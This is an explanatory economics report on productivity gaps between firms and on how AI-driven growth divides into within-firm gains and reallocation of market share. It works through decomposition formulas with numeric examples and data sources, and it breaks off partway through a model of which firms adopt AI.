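# Productivity differences between firms and the reallocation of market share as a channel for AI-driven growth

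## Why firms differ in productivity and why it matters for AI

Productivity is the amount a firm produces relative to the labor, equipment and materials it uses. It varies widely between firms, even among those that make the same product in the same country. This variation affects how a new technology such as artificial intelligence (AI) raises an economy's output. Some of the gain comes from firms becoming more productive, and the rest comes from customers, workers and capital moving to firms that are already more productive.

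Suppose two accounting firms pay for the same AI model. The first rebuilds its procedures around the model, and each of its accountants can now handle 50% more clients. The second gives its staff access but changes little else. The economy can then gain further if the second firm adopts the first firm's methods, or if it loses its clients, and eventually its accountants, to the first. Average productivity could end up the same either way. But both firms survive in the first case and only one does in the second, and there is no reason to expect improving a weak firm to take as long as replacing it.

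### Measuring productivity and AI use

The simplest measure is labor productivity, which is output or value added per worker or per hour worked. (Value added is a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services.) Labor productivity leaves out every other input, so a firm with twice the machinery per worker will usually score higher even if nobody there works any more cleverly. Total factor productivity (TFP) corrects for this by dividing output by all inputs combined. In the form economists use most often,

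TFP = Y / (K^a × L^b × M^c)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and M is materials. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by one percent. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, a survey of the field by the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson, describes TFP as "in some ways a measure of our ignorance". Whatever raises output without appearing in the data as an input, such as a good manager, ends up in TFP.

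Output is hard to measure too. Most datasets record a firm's revenue but not the number of units it sold, so researchers usually calculate revenue productivity, which equals physical productivity multiplied by price. Suppose two bakeries use identical inputs and each bakes 1,000 loaves a day. One has a rival across the street and charges $2 a loaf, while the other is the only bakery in town and charges $3. The second bakery's revenue productivity is 50 percent higher, even though both have the same physical productivity.

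Measures based on sales can also understate a firm's efficiency. Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, reports on work with Lucia Foster and John Haltiwanger on near-commodities such as cardboard boxes, white bread and sugar, for which they had data on physical quantities. Plants with higher physical productivity charged lower prices, so their sales understate how efficient they are. Plants with higher revenue productivity charged higher prices. Counting units, however, can miss improvements in the product. Syverson also describes valve makers whose computer-controlled machines made customized parts cheaper to produce. Customers will pay more for a part that suits them, and that gain appears in sales but not in the number of valves. Revenue per worker would therefore rise whether a firm used AI to improve its product or only to find out which customers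 would tolerate a higher price.

An AI adopter is a firm that uses AI at all, though sources define adoption differently. In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, Syverson took the share of companies that had adopted AI in a Census Bureau survey and weighted each company by its employment. One firm with 10,000 employees therefore counts as much as a thousand firms with ten, and the unweighted share could be quite different. Both accounting firms in the example above are adopters, so the label doesn't distinguish them. AI intensity, meaning how much a firm uses AI, is more informative. Researchers measure it by spending, by the number of AI-skilled staff, or by the number of business functions and tasks in which the firm uses AI. Even so, two firms that spend the same amount on the same model can get very different results.

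### How large the gaps are

Productivity dispersion is the spread of productivity across firms or plants in the same industry. A common measure is the productivity of the plant at the 90th percentile divided by that of the plant at the 10th. For total factor productivity (TFP), Syverson's survey reports an average ratio of 1.92 within narrowly defined US manufacturing industries. At that ratio, a saw-blade factory at the 90th percentile makes 192 blades with the same measured labor, machinery and materials that a factory at the 10th uses to make 100.

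That figure comes from the 1977 manufacturing census, and newer data show wider gaps. *Dispersion in Dispersion* (Cunningham, Foster et al., 2022) puts the average ratio at about 2.9 for 1997 to 2016. Part of the difference is probably because the study sorts plants into 86 industries, while Syverson used more than 400. But dispersion has also grown within a single consistent series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024), which compares plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles. The ratio between them rose from about 1.6 in 1987 to about 1.7 in 2021 for TFP, and from about 2.3 to about 2.6 for labor productivity.

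Most of this evidence is about factories, but much of the early use of AI is in services. The few figures that include services suggest that productivity gaps in services are at least as large. For example, Fox and Smeets found that the ratio of productivity at the 90th percentile to that at the 10th averaged 3.27 across eight Danish manufacturing and service industries.

The gaps also last. According to Syverson's survey, a plant typically carries 60 to 80 percent of its TFP lead or deficit into the next year. At 80 percent, about a third of a lead would remain after five years. More productive plants are also more likely to survive in almost every country, period and industry studied.

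### Why weaker firms neither catch up nor disappear

Obvious characteristics explain very little of the variation in productivity within industries. Cunningham and colleagues found that a plant's size, age or state each accounted for less than 1.5 percent of it. The quality of the workforce explains only somewhat more. In a 2009 version of the Danish research, which Syverson's survey covers, adjusting for workers' education, experience and industry tenure lowered the 90th-to-10th percentile productivity ratio only from 3.74 to 3.36.

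Management explains part of the difference in productivity between firms. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen had interviewers telephone plant managers at over 700 medium-sized firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and score them on 18 practices, such as how they set targets and promote people. Firms at the 75th percentile of the management score had total factor productivity (TFP) between 3.2 and 7.5 percent higher than firms at the 25th. That is 10 to 23 percent of the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles of TFP, which is a lot for one factor but leaves most of the gap unexplained.

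Good management overlaps with a broader cause of productivity differences, investment in things that accountants do not record as assets. One of these is organization capital, the durable know-how specific to a firm, such as routines and redesigned processes, that makes production more efficient. Syverson, Steven Levitt and John List studied how it accumulated at a car assembly plant, where defects per vehicle fell by more than 80 percent in the first eight weeks of production. When a second shift started, its defect rate was lower than the first shift's from the start, so much of the learning must have been built into the plant's equipment and procedures rather than held in the workers' heads. Every competitor can easily buy an AI model, but Syverson expects AI to require a great deal of this kind of investment, because a company has to train its workers and redesign its processes before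 the technology pays off.

Know-how that passes between two shifts within weeks seems to take far longer to reach a competitor, or productivity gaps between firms would close sooner than they do. Imitation costs money, and the imitator may not know which of a rival's habits matter. Cunningham and colleagues list the cost of adopting new technologies and practices among the possible causes of dispersion, but they do not try to measure how much it contributes. They find that between 1997 and 2016, the TFP gap between plants at the 99th and 90th percentiles grew about four times as much, in logarithms, as the gap between the 75th and the 25th. This fits the idea that the best firms are hard to copy, but rising markups (the ratio of price to marginal cost) at the top plants could produce the same pattern, since the data measure revenue productivity.

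Less productive firms can survive alongside the best one. In the model that Syverson's survey sets out, a firm stays in business as long as it is productive enough for its revenue to cover its wages and fixed costs. It may still manage this when it has a more efficient rival, because the rival's costs may rise as it expands, or its product may not suit everyone. Ready-mixed concrete, for example, is much the same everywhere but expensive to transport, so an unproductive plant with no competitor nearby can survive. Syverson found that where construction is dense and buyers have several plants within reach, average productivity is higher, productivity varies less between plants, and the least productive plants are more productive than those elsewhere. Regulation, scarce credit, and the cost of hiring, firing and moving equipment can also protect weak firms. If AI-using firms do take business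 from others, this would probably happen sooner where customers can switch easily.

### Misallocation and the dispute over measuring it

Misallocation means that an economy could produce more with the same workers and capital by distributing them differently among firms. The best-known attempt to measure it is *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2009). Hsieh and Klenow illustrate the idea with two firms that have identical technology. One has political connections and borrows cheaply from a state bank, while the other pays high rates to informal lenders. The first firm keeps buying machines until the last one adds little, and the second stops while another machine would still add a lot, so moving a machine from the first to the second would raise total output. In their model, an efficient plant that faces no barriers expands and lowers its price until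 its revenue productivity matches that of its competitors, so any remaining difference must reflect a barrier or a subsidy. They calculated that reducing these differences to the US level would raise manufacturing TFP by 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to 60 percent in India. Eliminating them within the United States would have raised it by 30 to 43 percent there.

The main objection is that revenue productivity can differ between plants for reasons unrelated to barriers. Haltiwanger, Kulick and Syverson (2018), in *Misallocation Measures*, point out that the method works only if a plant that becomes 10 percent more efficient also cuts its price by about 10 percent. They tested this in 11 product markets with separate data on prices and quantities, and it failed in all of them. Efficient plants passed on only part of their cost advantage through lower prices, so they had high revenue productivity,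 which the method treats as evidence of barriers. Some of the measured gap also comes from misreported sales and inputs. Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2020), in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, estimated how much, using the fact that when a plant's revenue is overstated, its measured revenue grows too little relative to its inputs. Their correction lowered the potential gains from reallocation by 20 percent in India and 60 percent in the United States.

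Even after the correction, there is substantial room for improvement. By their estimate, US manufacturing produces somewhat more than two thirds of what it could if every plant's inputs were equally valuable at the margin. Markets may not close that gap unaided. *The Sources of Capital Misallocation* (David and Venkateswaran, 2019) found that the cost of adjusting capital and uncertainty about the future explained only a modest part of the differences in value added per unit of capital among Chinese manufacturers. These two factors explained more of the differences among large US firms, but still less than half. Most of the differences had other, firm-specific causes, including one that stays fixed over time. An AI model that is available to everyone does not remove these causes.

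### Telling the two channels apart

The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Product Helps Us Understand Economic Performance By Industry* (2019) describes how an industry's productivity grows when individual plants improve or when more productive plants absorb the resources of less productive ones. The within-firm gain is the growth from firms becoming more productive at a given size. Reallocation is the growth from activity moving between firms, including when firms open and close.

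Suppose the two accounting firms have 100 accountants each, and each accountant handled 100 clients before AI. The first firm's accountants now handle 150, a within-firm gain that lifts the industry average to 125. If the second firm catches up, the average reaches 150 through another within-firm gain. If all of the second firm's clients and accountants instead move to the first, and the first stays as productive as it grows, the average also reaches 150, but through reallocation. If only half of them move, it reaches 137.5. Reallocation can raise the average only while one firm is more productive than the other and some accountants still work at the less productive one. Once everyone works at the leader, average productivity grows only as fast as the leader improves.

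Both channels operate in real industries, and economists have several formulas for splitting the total between them. The evidence should still look different depending on which channel dominates.

| What to observe | If firms mostly improve | If activity mostly moves |
|---|---|---|
| The same firms before and after they adopt AI | Productivity rises at most adopters, including late ones | Productivity rises sharply at a few firms and little at the rest |
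| Shares of sales and employment | Change little | Shift toward the firms that use AI best |
| Openings and closures | Continue at the usual rate | Speed up, as weak firms close and more productive ones open |
| Productivity dispersion | Narrows as weaker firms improve | Widens, then narrows as weaker firms shrink or close |

The pattern in the last cell has a precedent in US data. Foster, Grim and colleagues (2021), in *Innovation, Productivity Dispersion, and Productivity Growth*, found that a surge of new firms in an industry led first to wider dispersion and then, after a further delay, to faster productivity growth. They interpret this as a period of experimentation, after which the successful firms grow and the others shrink or close. Cunningham, Foster and colleagues, in *Productivity Dispersion, Entry, and Growth in U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, found support for the same sequence,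 especially in high-tech manufacturing. However, widening dispersion alone does not establish that this process is under way, because it would also appear in the early years of a technology that every firm eventually masters. Researchers have to follow individual firms to learn whether the laggards improved or went out of business.

Growth at AI-using firms is also hard to interpret. Well-run firms tend to expand anyway and may be the first to try a new tool, so adopters could gain market share without any help from AI. Even when AI does bring a firm more customers, the firm may not be more efficient. In the near-commodity industries that Syverson studied with Foster and Haltiwanger, a change in demand for a plant's product affected the plant's chance of survival four times as much as an equal-sized change in its physical productivity did. If AI mainly helps firms advertise or keep customers,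 sales and jobs could move toward the firms that use it while the economy produces little more than before.

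## How growth is divided between gains inside firms and shifts between them

Economists measure an industry's productivity as an average across its firms, weighted by size. They then split the change in that average into the part due to changes in firms' own productivity (within-firm gains) and the part due to changes in their relative sizes (reallocation). Several formulas do this, and they give different answers for the same industry.

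Take an industry with two firms. Firm A adopts AI and firm B does not. At first A has 40 percent of the workers and produces 120 per worker (in thousands of dollars a year, say), while B has 60 percent of the workers and produces 80 per worker. A few years later each firm has half of the workers. A now produces 132 per worker and B still produces 80. The industry's productivity is

P = Σ s × p

where s is a firm's share of the industry's workers, p is its output per worker, and Σ means adding up over all firms. P rises from 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 80 = 96 to 0.5 × 132 + 0.5 × 80 = 106, so there are 10 points of growth to divide.

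### Following each firm over time

One standard formula comes from Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*. For firms that exist at both dates, it is

ΔP = Σ s1 × Δp + Σ Δs × (p1 − P1) + Σ Δs × Δp

Here s1, p1 and P1 are the values at the first date, and Δ means the change between the two dates.

The within term, Σ s1 × Δp, is each firm's improvement multiplied by its original share of workers. Only A improved, so the term is 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 points. The between term, Σ Δs × (p1 − P1), is each firm's change in share multiplied by the difference between its original productivity and the original industry average. A's share rose by 0.1 and it started 24 points above the average, which adds 2.4 points. B's share fell by 0.1 and it started 16 points below the average, which adds 1.6, for a total of 4.0.

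The remaining 1.2 points are the cross term, Σ Δs × Δp. The within term counts A's improvement only for the workers A had at the start, and the cross term counts it for the workers who moved from B (0.1 × 12 = 1.2). The cross term would be zero unless A had both grown and improved, so there is no obvious reason to assign it to either the within term or reallocation. Reallocation accounts for 5.2 points, or 52 percent of the growth, if it includes the cross term, and 40 percent if it doesn't.

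Zvi Griliches and Haim Regev, in a 1995 study of Israeli industry, used a formula with no cross term:

ΔP = Σ s̄ × Δp + Σ Δs × (p̄ − P̄)

A bar means the average of the values at the two dates. A's average share is 45 percent, so the within term is 0.45 × 12 = 5.4, and the between term is the remaining 4.6. When no firm enters or leaves, this formula splits the cross term equally between the within and between terms.

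Averaging each plant's share of the industry's hours over the two dates reduces the effect of reporting errors, as Foster and colleagues explain in their 2001 chapter, but the within-plant term then includes some reallocation. Suppose a plant overstates its workers' hours one year and reports them correctly the next. Its productivity will seem to jump while its share of hours seems to fall. Their own formula, which doesn't average the shares, then shows a large within-plant gain and a negative cross term, although nothing changed at the plant.

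### Comparing two snapshots

Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes took a different approach in a 1996 study of telecommunications equipment makers. Their formula does not follow individual firms. It splits the level of productivity at a single date:

P = m + Σ (s − 1/n) × (p − m)

where n is the number of firms and m is their simple average productivity, in which every firm counts equally whatever its size. Economists call the other term the covariance. It is positive when the more productive firms tend to be the larger ones. Growth in m counts as the within-firm gain, and growth in the covariance counts as reallocation.

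In the example, the simple average of productivity, m, starts at 100. Firm A has 40% of the workers, 10 percentage points less than an equal share, and its productivity is 20 above m. Firm B has 60% of the workers, and its productivity is 20 below m. The covariance is therefore (−0.1 × 20) + (0.1 × −20) = −4. It is negative because the less productive firm is larger. At the second date, m is 106 and the firms are the same size, so the covariance is zero. The within-firm gain is the 6-point rise in m, and the gain from reallocation is the 4-point rise in the covariance.

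| Formula | Within-firm gain | Reallocation | Reallocation as a share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster-Haltiwanger-Krizan | 4.8 | 5.2 (4.0 between, 1.2 cross) | 52% |
| Griliches-Regev | 5.4 | 4.6 | 46% |
| Olley-Pakes | 6.0 | 4.0 | 40% |

All three describe the same two firms. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, prefer the Olley-Pakes approach partly because it fits economic models in which the market sets each firm's size according to its productivity. Foster and colleagues add that reporting errors affect differences between firms at one date less than they affect changes over time.

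But the Olley-Pakes measure of reallocation can rise even when no workers move between firms. Suppose one large firm employs half of an industry's workers and fifty small firms employ 1 percent each. The large firm adopts AI and raises its output per worker by 10 units, while every firm keeps the same number of workers. The industry's productivity rises by 5. The simple average across the 51 firms rises by only 0.2, and the other 4.8 goes into the covariance because the large firm is now further ahead of the others. Under Olley-Pakes, 96 percent of this growth would count as reallocation, while under the other two formulas none of it would. This difference could matter a great deal for measuring AI-driven growth if large firms adopt AI first.

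### Adding firms that open and close

Now suppose a new firm, C, opens between the two dates. By the second date it has 10 percent of the workers, all taken from B, and produces 150 per worker. A still has half the workers, and B has the remaining 40 percent. The industry's productivity reaches 113, a gain of 17 points.

Foster-Haltiwanger-Krizan handles this with two more terms:

e × (E2 − P1) + x × (P1 − X1)

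where e is the entrants' share of workers at the second date and E2 is their average productivity then, while x and X1 are the share and average productivity, at the first date, of firms that later closed. C's contribution is 0.1 × (150 − 96) = 5.4. Griliches-Regev replaces P1 with the average of the industry's productivity at the two dates, which is 104.5 here, and C's contribution falls to 4.55.

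Melitz and Polanec object that both formulas compare entrants partly with the industry's past. They imagine an industry of identical firms that all improve at the same rate. If some of them close and identical new ones take their place, productivity grows exactly as it would have without any turnover. Foster-Haltiwanger-Krizan nonetheless gives entry some of the growth, because the new firms are more productive than the industry used to be. Melitz and Polanec instead compare each group with the surviving firms at the same date:

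ΔP = Δm + Δc + e × (E2 − S2) + x × (S1 − X1)

S1 and S2 are the size-weighted average productivity of the surviving firms at the two dates. The terms m and c are the Olley-Pakes simple average and covariance, calculated for survivors only.

At the second date, the survivors, A and B, employ five ninths and four ninths of the workers outside C, so S2 is 108.9. Entry therefore contributes 0.1 × (150 − 108.9) = 4.1 of the 17 points. The within-firm gain is still 6. The covariance rises from −4 to 2.9, so reallocation between A and B contributes 6.9. No firm closed, so the exit term is zero.

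| Formula | Within-firm gain | Reallocation between A and B | Entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster-Haltiwanger-Krizan | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 17 |
| Griliches-Regev | 5.4 | 7.05 | 4.55 | 17 |
| Melitz-Polanec | 6.0 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 17 |

The 4.1 points measure how much average productivity would fall if C and its workers vanished, but this understates what C added to the industry. If C had never opened and its workers had stayed at B, productivity would have been 106 rather than 113, a difference of 7 points. The other 2.9 points appear under reallocation between A and B, because losing workers to C made B smaller relative to A.

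The choice between these formulas matters most when productivity is growing fast. Melitz and Polanec applied all three to Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, when labor productivity rose by 50 log points (a log point is roughly a percent for small changes). The Foster-Haltiwanger-Krizan formula attributes 9.9 of those points to entrants, and the Griliches-Regev formula attributes 4.1. Under the Melitz-Polanec formula, entry contributed −2.3 points because new firms were less productive than survivors in every year. If AI raised productivity quickly across an industry, the older formulas could attribute much of the growth to startups even if they were no more productive than other firms.

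### Choices that change the result

The example uses shares of workers as weights, but researchers also use shares of output or value added. Foster and colleagues calculated how much of the growth in output per hour in US manufacturing from 1977 to 1987 came from gains within plants. Their own formula gave 77 percent when they weighted plants by hours worked and 45 percent when they weighted them by output. The Griliches-Regev formula gave 70 and 64 percent.

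Part of the reason is that some plants become more productive by shrinking. Steel plants cut their workforces heavily over the same decade, and output per hour rose. With hours as weights, the within term accounted for 93 percent of the industry's growth and the cross term for −23 percent.

The same thing would happen if firms used AI mainly to cut staff. Suppose firm A again starts with 40 of the industry's 100 workers but uses AI to make the same output with 32, while B does not change. Each firm still makes half of the industry's output, so with output weights there is no reallocation. With employment weights, A's share falls from 40 to about 35 percent. Foster-Haltiwanger-Krizan gives a within-firm gain of 12 points and reallocation of −3.7, as though the industry had lost productivity because workers left its more productive firm. None of these formulas accounts for what happens to the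 eight workers who left, who may be unemployed or doing something more useful in another industry.

Most studies also use logarithms of productivity to measure proportional changes. Using logarithms in the original two-firm example raises the Olley-Pakes reallocation share from 40 to 46 percent. In Slovenia, the share was lower with logarithms. Melitz and Polanec found that reallocation made up 27 percent of the surviving firms' labor productivity growth over the five years when they used logarithms, and 36 percent in the version they designed for ordinary units.

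Another choice is whether to decompose labor productivity or TFP. *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a study of European firms published by the Bank for International Settlements, found that adopting AI raised labor productivity by 4 percent on average, mainly because workers had more capital. A labor productivity decomposition would count that as a within-firm gain, while a TFP decomposition would leave most of it out. The result may differ for firms that rent their AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 executives and found that AI use at most firms was shallow and consisted mainly of subscriptions. A subscription is a service bought from another firm, so its cost lowers value added per worker but not sales per worker.

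The length of the period studied matters because the effects of entry and exit accumulate. In the studies that Foster and colleagues reviewed, US manufacturing plants that closed within a year had about 2 percent of employment at the start, while plants that closed within ten years had 28 percent. New plants also tend to improve as they learn, and the least productive ones close, so a one-year comparison measures new plants when their average productivity is lowest. A decomposition that covers only the first year or two of a new AI tool will therefore tend to make entry and exit look unimportant.

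Short spans also pick up noise and the business cycle. For 1977 to 1982, a period that ended in a deep manufacturing slump, Foster and colleagues' formula gives a negative within-plant contribution to TFP growth, but a within-plant contribution to labor productivity growth that is larger than total labor productivity growth. AI may make the noise worse. *From the firm- to the application-level (2026)*, a review of how researchers measure AI use, lists a French study in which AI use made firms' productivity growth more volatile, mostly at firms that bought their AI rather than developing it. Results can also depend on the starting date. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, found that AI investment was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade.

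Finally, the result depends on what the data count as a separate business. If A and B were two offices of one company, data on offices would show the mix of improvement and reallocation calculated above, while data on companies would show all 10 points as a within-firm gain. A merger can have the same effect, since movement between two firms becomes movement inside one. Some data cover only companies listed on a stock exchange. If A is listed and B is privately owned, such data would show one firm whose productivity rose by 10 percent, and no reallocation. A company can also disappear from these data because a buyer took it private, even though it is still in business.

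### Prices, markups and the next worker

The example has so far ignored prices, but researchers mostly have only revenue data. Suppose A's revenue per worker rose from 120 to 132 only because it raised its prices by 10 percent. At the original prices, A still produces 120 per worker, and the industry's productivity has risen from 96 to 100 entirely because workers moved to A. But the revenue figures are the same as in the earlier example, so Foster-Haltiwanger-Krizan still gives a within-firm gain of 4.8. Researchers usually adjust revenue for the industry's average price, which removes part of the error but still makes A look more efficient than it is and B less efficient.

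A rise in A's markup would therefore look like a gain in efficiency. If the researcher weights firms by sales, a higher markup can also increase A's share even if A serves no more customers. Revenue can also make startups look less productive than they are. Melitz and Polanec cite research by Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson which found that entrants charge less than established firms. Revenue productivity also reflects the barriers and subsidies that Hsieh and Klenow tried to measure, so a change in lending rules could alter the split even if no firm changed its methods.

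Even with perfect data on physical output, the formulas treat each worker who moves from B to A as adding the full gap in output per worker, which was 40 at the start. But A's lead may come from machines that its existing staff already use all day, in which case one more worker would add much less. The economy's gain from the move depends on how much the next worker adds at each firm, and average output per worker can be a poor guide to that. In *Measuring Aggregate Productivity Growth Using Plant-Level Data*, Petrin and Levinsohn instead define aggregate productivity growth as the change in what the economy delivers to final buyers minus the change in the cost of its labor and capital, and then divide that into technical efficiency and reallocation. This comes closer to measuring what people gain, but it requires the researcher to deal with adjustment costs, fixed costs and market power.

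### Why the split does not show what AI caused

When Foster and colleagues concluded that reallocation played an important role in labor productivity growth, they added "at least in an accounting sense". The qualification matters for AI because the formulas give the same split whatever caused the changes. In the two-firm example, AI added all 10 points if it was the reason that A improved and also the reason that A won B's business. If B was shrinking anyway because its owner wanted to retire, A would have grown to half of the industry without AI and productivity would have reached 100, so AI added 6 points. And if A would have made the same improvements with ordinary software, AI added nothing.

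A firm that adopts AI and then expands contributes to both the within-firm gain and reallocation, so the split between them does not separate the effect of AI from other causes. In the Foster-Haltiwanger-Krizan version, A accounts for all 4.8 points of the within-firm gain, 2.4 of the 4 points of the between term, and all of the cross term. Competition can also lead firms to improve internally. If B had reorganized because it feared losing more clients to A, its improvement would count as a within-firm gain, even though the threat of reallocation had caused it.

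It is just as risky to use a decomposition to predict what would happen if workers moved less or more. Filippucci, Gal and Schief show this for movement between industries in *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*. Workers have tended to move from industries where productivity grows fast to industries where it grows slowly, so the usual formula gives a negative reallocation term. This seems to imply that the economy would have been richer if workers had stayed where they were.

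Measuring growth at the original prices can make a useful shift of workers between industries look harmful. Suppose that 50 workers make software and 50 cut hair, that each produces one unit, and that people always want one unit of software with each haircut. AI then doubles the output of each software worker. If nobody moves, there are 100 units of software but still only 50 haircuts, so consumers have no use for the extra software. If about 17 software workers switch to cutting hair, there are about 67 units of each. At the original prices, total output grows by 50 percent if nobody moves and by only about 33 percent if workers switch. But the number of complete pairs rises by about a third if workers switch and doesn't rise at all if nobody moves.

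The formula leaves out changes in relative prices, which matter because unwanted software quickly becomes cheap. Filippucci and colleagues add a term for this and show, in a model with perfectly competitive markets, that blocking the movement of workers lowers prices in the fast-growing industry enough to outweigh the apparent benefit. The case is extreme when applied to A and B, because people do not need products from rival firms in fixed pairs. Even so, A would probably have to cut its prices or find new kinds of customers if it took over the whole industry.

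### What a decomposition for AI would need

To measure how much AI contributes through each channel, researchers would need to know which firms used AI and when, and link this to records of each firm's output, labor, capital and purchases. The records would have to begin before adoption and include private companies, new firms and firms that later closed. Researchers would also need separate price data to distinguish efficiency from markups.

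The researcher could then calculate the within-firm gain separately for adopters and non-adopters, and measure how much activity had moved from one group to the other. Melitz and Polanec note that their method works for groups of firms as well as for individual firms. But a firm that starts using AI between the two dates would switch groups along with all its workers, which would look like reallocation even though nobody had changed jobs. One solution is to sort firms by whether they used AI at a fixed date. Even then, measuring AI's effect on adopters would require an estimate of how each firm's productivity and size would have changed without AI, for example from similar firms that could not yet get the technology.

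As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full decomposition that separates the within-firm, between-firm, entry and exit terms by AI adoption. The closest is probably Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*. They used records of when firms installed AI products and found that adopters' TFP rose by about 8.9 percent relative to non-adopters', while non-adopters' TFP fell. Weighting these changes by firm size and adding them up, they estimated that AI raised aggregate TFP by about 0.61 percent in a typical year after adoption. The method is based on a 1978 result by Charles Hulten, which assumes that every input is already equally valuable wherever it is used. Moving a worker from one firm to another then makes no difference at the margin, so there is no reallocation term. The sample is 2,600 listed US companies outside finance that filed patents, so it excludes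 most of the small and private firms that might lose business to them.

*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) decomposes US productivity growth by industry and compares each industry's contribution with the share of its firms using AI. Differences in AI use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in how much the contributions had changed since the 2010s. But industry totals cannot separate gains inside firms from reallocation between firms in the same industry.

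The United States has the main data needed, but in separate sources. The Census Bureau's Longitudinal Business Database, which Foster and colleagues used in their 2021 study, follows about 6 million firms a year, including private ones, and records openings and closures. Information on AI comes from surveys, including the Annual Business Survey. Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* that this survey samples about 300,000 firms in most years and 850,000 in economic census years. They stress that asking the same questions repeatedly is critical for studying the causes and consequences of adoption, but so far the questions have changed. The 2018 survey asked about technologies such as machine vision and voice recognition, some of which would not count as AI today, and the 2019 survey asked about AI itself.

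*Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag 2026) lists further gaps in the data. The Annual Business Survey does not include questions about AI every year, and its results are about two years old when they come out. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey has new figures every two weeks, but only about 10 to 15 percent of the firms contacted respond. In November 2025 the Census Bureau also broadened that survey's question from AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any business function, and the share of firms reporting AI use rose from 10 to 17 percent. A decomposition that ignored the change in wording would count firms as new adopters even though their use of AI had not changed. Surveys also cannot reach firms that have already shut down, so there is no record of whether such a firm used AI unless an earlier survey included it.

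Researchers would also have to decide what kind of AI activity to count. Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that datasets on firms that invent AI can lead to different conclusions from datasets on firms that use it.

*The economic impact of artificial intelligence (2026)*, a study of Italian firms, shows that it is feasible to link a new AI survey to company balance sheets and to records that match workers with their employers. It used the linked data to estimate what happened to firms that adopted AI, but not how much of the industry's growth came from gains inside firms and how much from shifts between them. About 10 percent of the firms were using AI in 2024 and nearly 30 percent planned to start within two years, so later surveys could follow many firms from before adoption to after it. In the United States, the 2025 wave of the Annual Integrated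 Economic Survey is due to include a question on how much firms spend on AI, which would measure intensity as well as adoption. As of mid-2026, the survey's newest available results were for 2023.

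## What economic models predict about which firms adopt AI and grow

Economic models can show what determines the split between within-firm gains and reallocation, even before anyone has the data to measure it. Most models of AI and competition start with a firm whose costs fall below its rivals'. They differ in how much business that firm takes and whether its rivals can catch up.

### From lower costs to a larger market share

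A firm that cuts its costs with AI gains customers only if it charges less, or offers more for the same price, and if customers are willing to switch. Economists measure this willingness with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 5, a firm that lowers its price by 1 percent relative to a rival sells about 5 percent more units relative to that rival. In the standard model, which Beraja and Talamàs (2026) set out in an appendix to *The Value of Organizational Learning Technologies*, each firm makes its own version of a product and earns revenue of

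r = E × (p / P)^(1−σ)

where E is total spending on the product, p is the firm's price and P is an index of all firms' prices. A firm whose price is 10 percent below its rival's therefore earns 0.9^(1−σ) times as much revenue. That is 1.11 times as much if σ is 2, and 1.52 times as much if σ is 5. If σ were 1, revenue would not change at all, because the lower price would exactly cancel out the extra units.

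Suppose two firms each produce 100 units per worker, and one adopts AI and passes the whole cost saving on to its customers. Labor is the only cost, so each firm's share of the workers ends up equal to its share of revenue. The table divides the resulting productivity growth using the Foster-Haltiwanger-Krizan formula. Because the firms start equally productive, all of the reallocation appears in the cross term.

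| Adopter's starting share | Rise in its output per worker | σ | Its final share | Within-firm gain | Reallocation | Reallocation as a share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 2 | 53% | 5.6 | 0.3 | 5% |
| 50% | 11% | 5 | 60% | 5.6 | 1.2 | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 60% | 25 | 5 | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 84% | 25 | 16.8 | 40% |
| 10% | 50% | 5 | 36% | 5 | 13 | 72% |

An 11 percent rise in output per worker is equivalent to a 10 percent fall in unit cost. When the gap between firms is that small, reallocation adds little even if customers switch easily, because each worker who moves to a more productive firm produces only 11 percent more. Reallocation adds much more when AI makes some firms far more productive than others and customers respond strongly to price.

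The last row shows that the adopter's starting size matters just as much. If the best user of AI begins with a tenth of the industry, most of the growth has to come from its expansion, but if it already employs most of the industry's workers, few are left to move to it. Which channel is larger therefore depends heavily on which firms adopt first.

These figures probably overstate reallocation, because efficient firms pass on only part of their savings to customers, as Haltiwanger and colleagues found. If the adopter with 10 percent lower costs cut its price by only 5 percent, its revenue at σ = 5 would be 1.23 times its rival's instead of 1.52 times.

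### A model in which large firms adopt first

Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) present the most detailed model of these effects for AI in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco working paper. Each firm in the model makes its own product, and some firms are more productive than others. A firm can produce with ordinary workers alone, or it can also use AI and hire people with AI skills to run it. The AI and its operators can then do some of the ordinary workers' jobs.

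Using AI involves a fixed cost, which represents expenses such as reorganizing production, training employees and dealing with data security. If AI saves a dollar per unit and the fixed cost is $100,000, a firm that sells a million units a year should adopt it, but a firm that sells 10,000 should not. In Firooz and colleagues' model, the fixed cost is somewhat higher for more productive firms, but those firms sell so much more that they still gain more from adopting AI. As a result, all firms above a certain level of productivity adopt AI, and none below it do. A firm that crosses this threshold produces more and employs more people in total, even though AI replaces some of the work.

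Larger firms also charge higher markups. The formula for the elasticity of demand that a firm faces is

σ × q^(−ε/σ)

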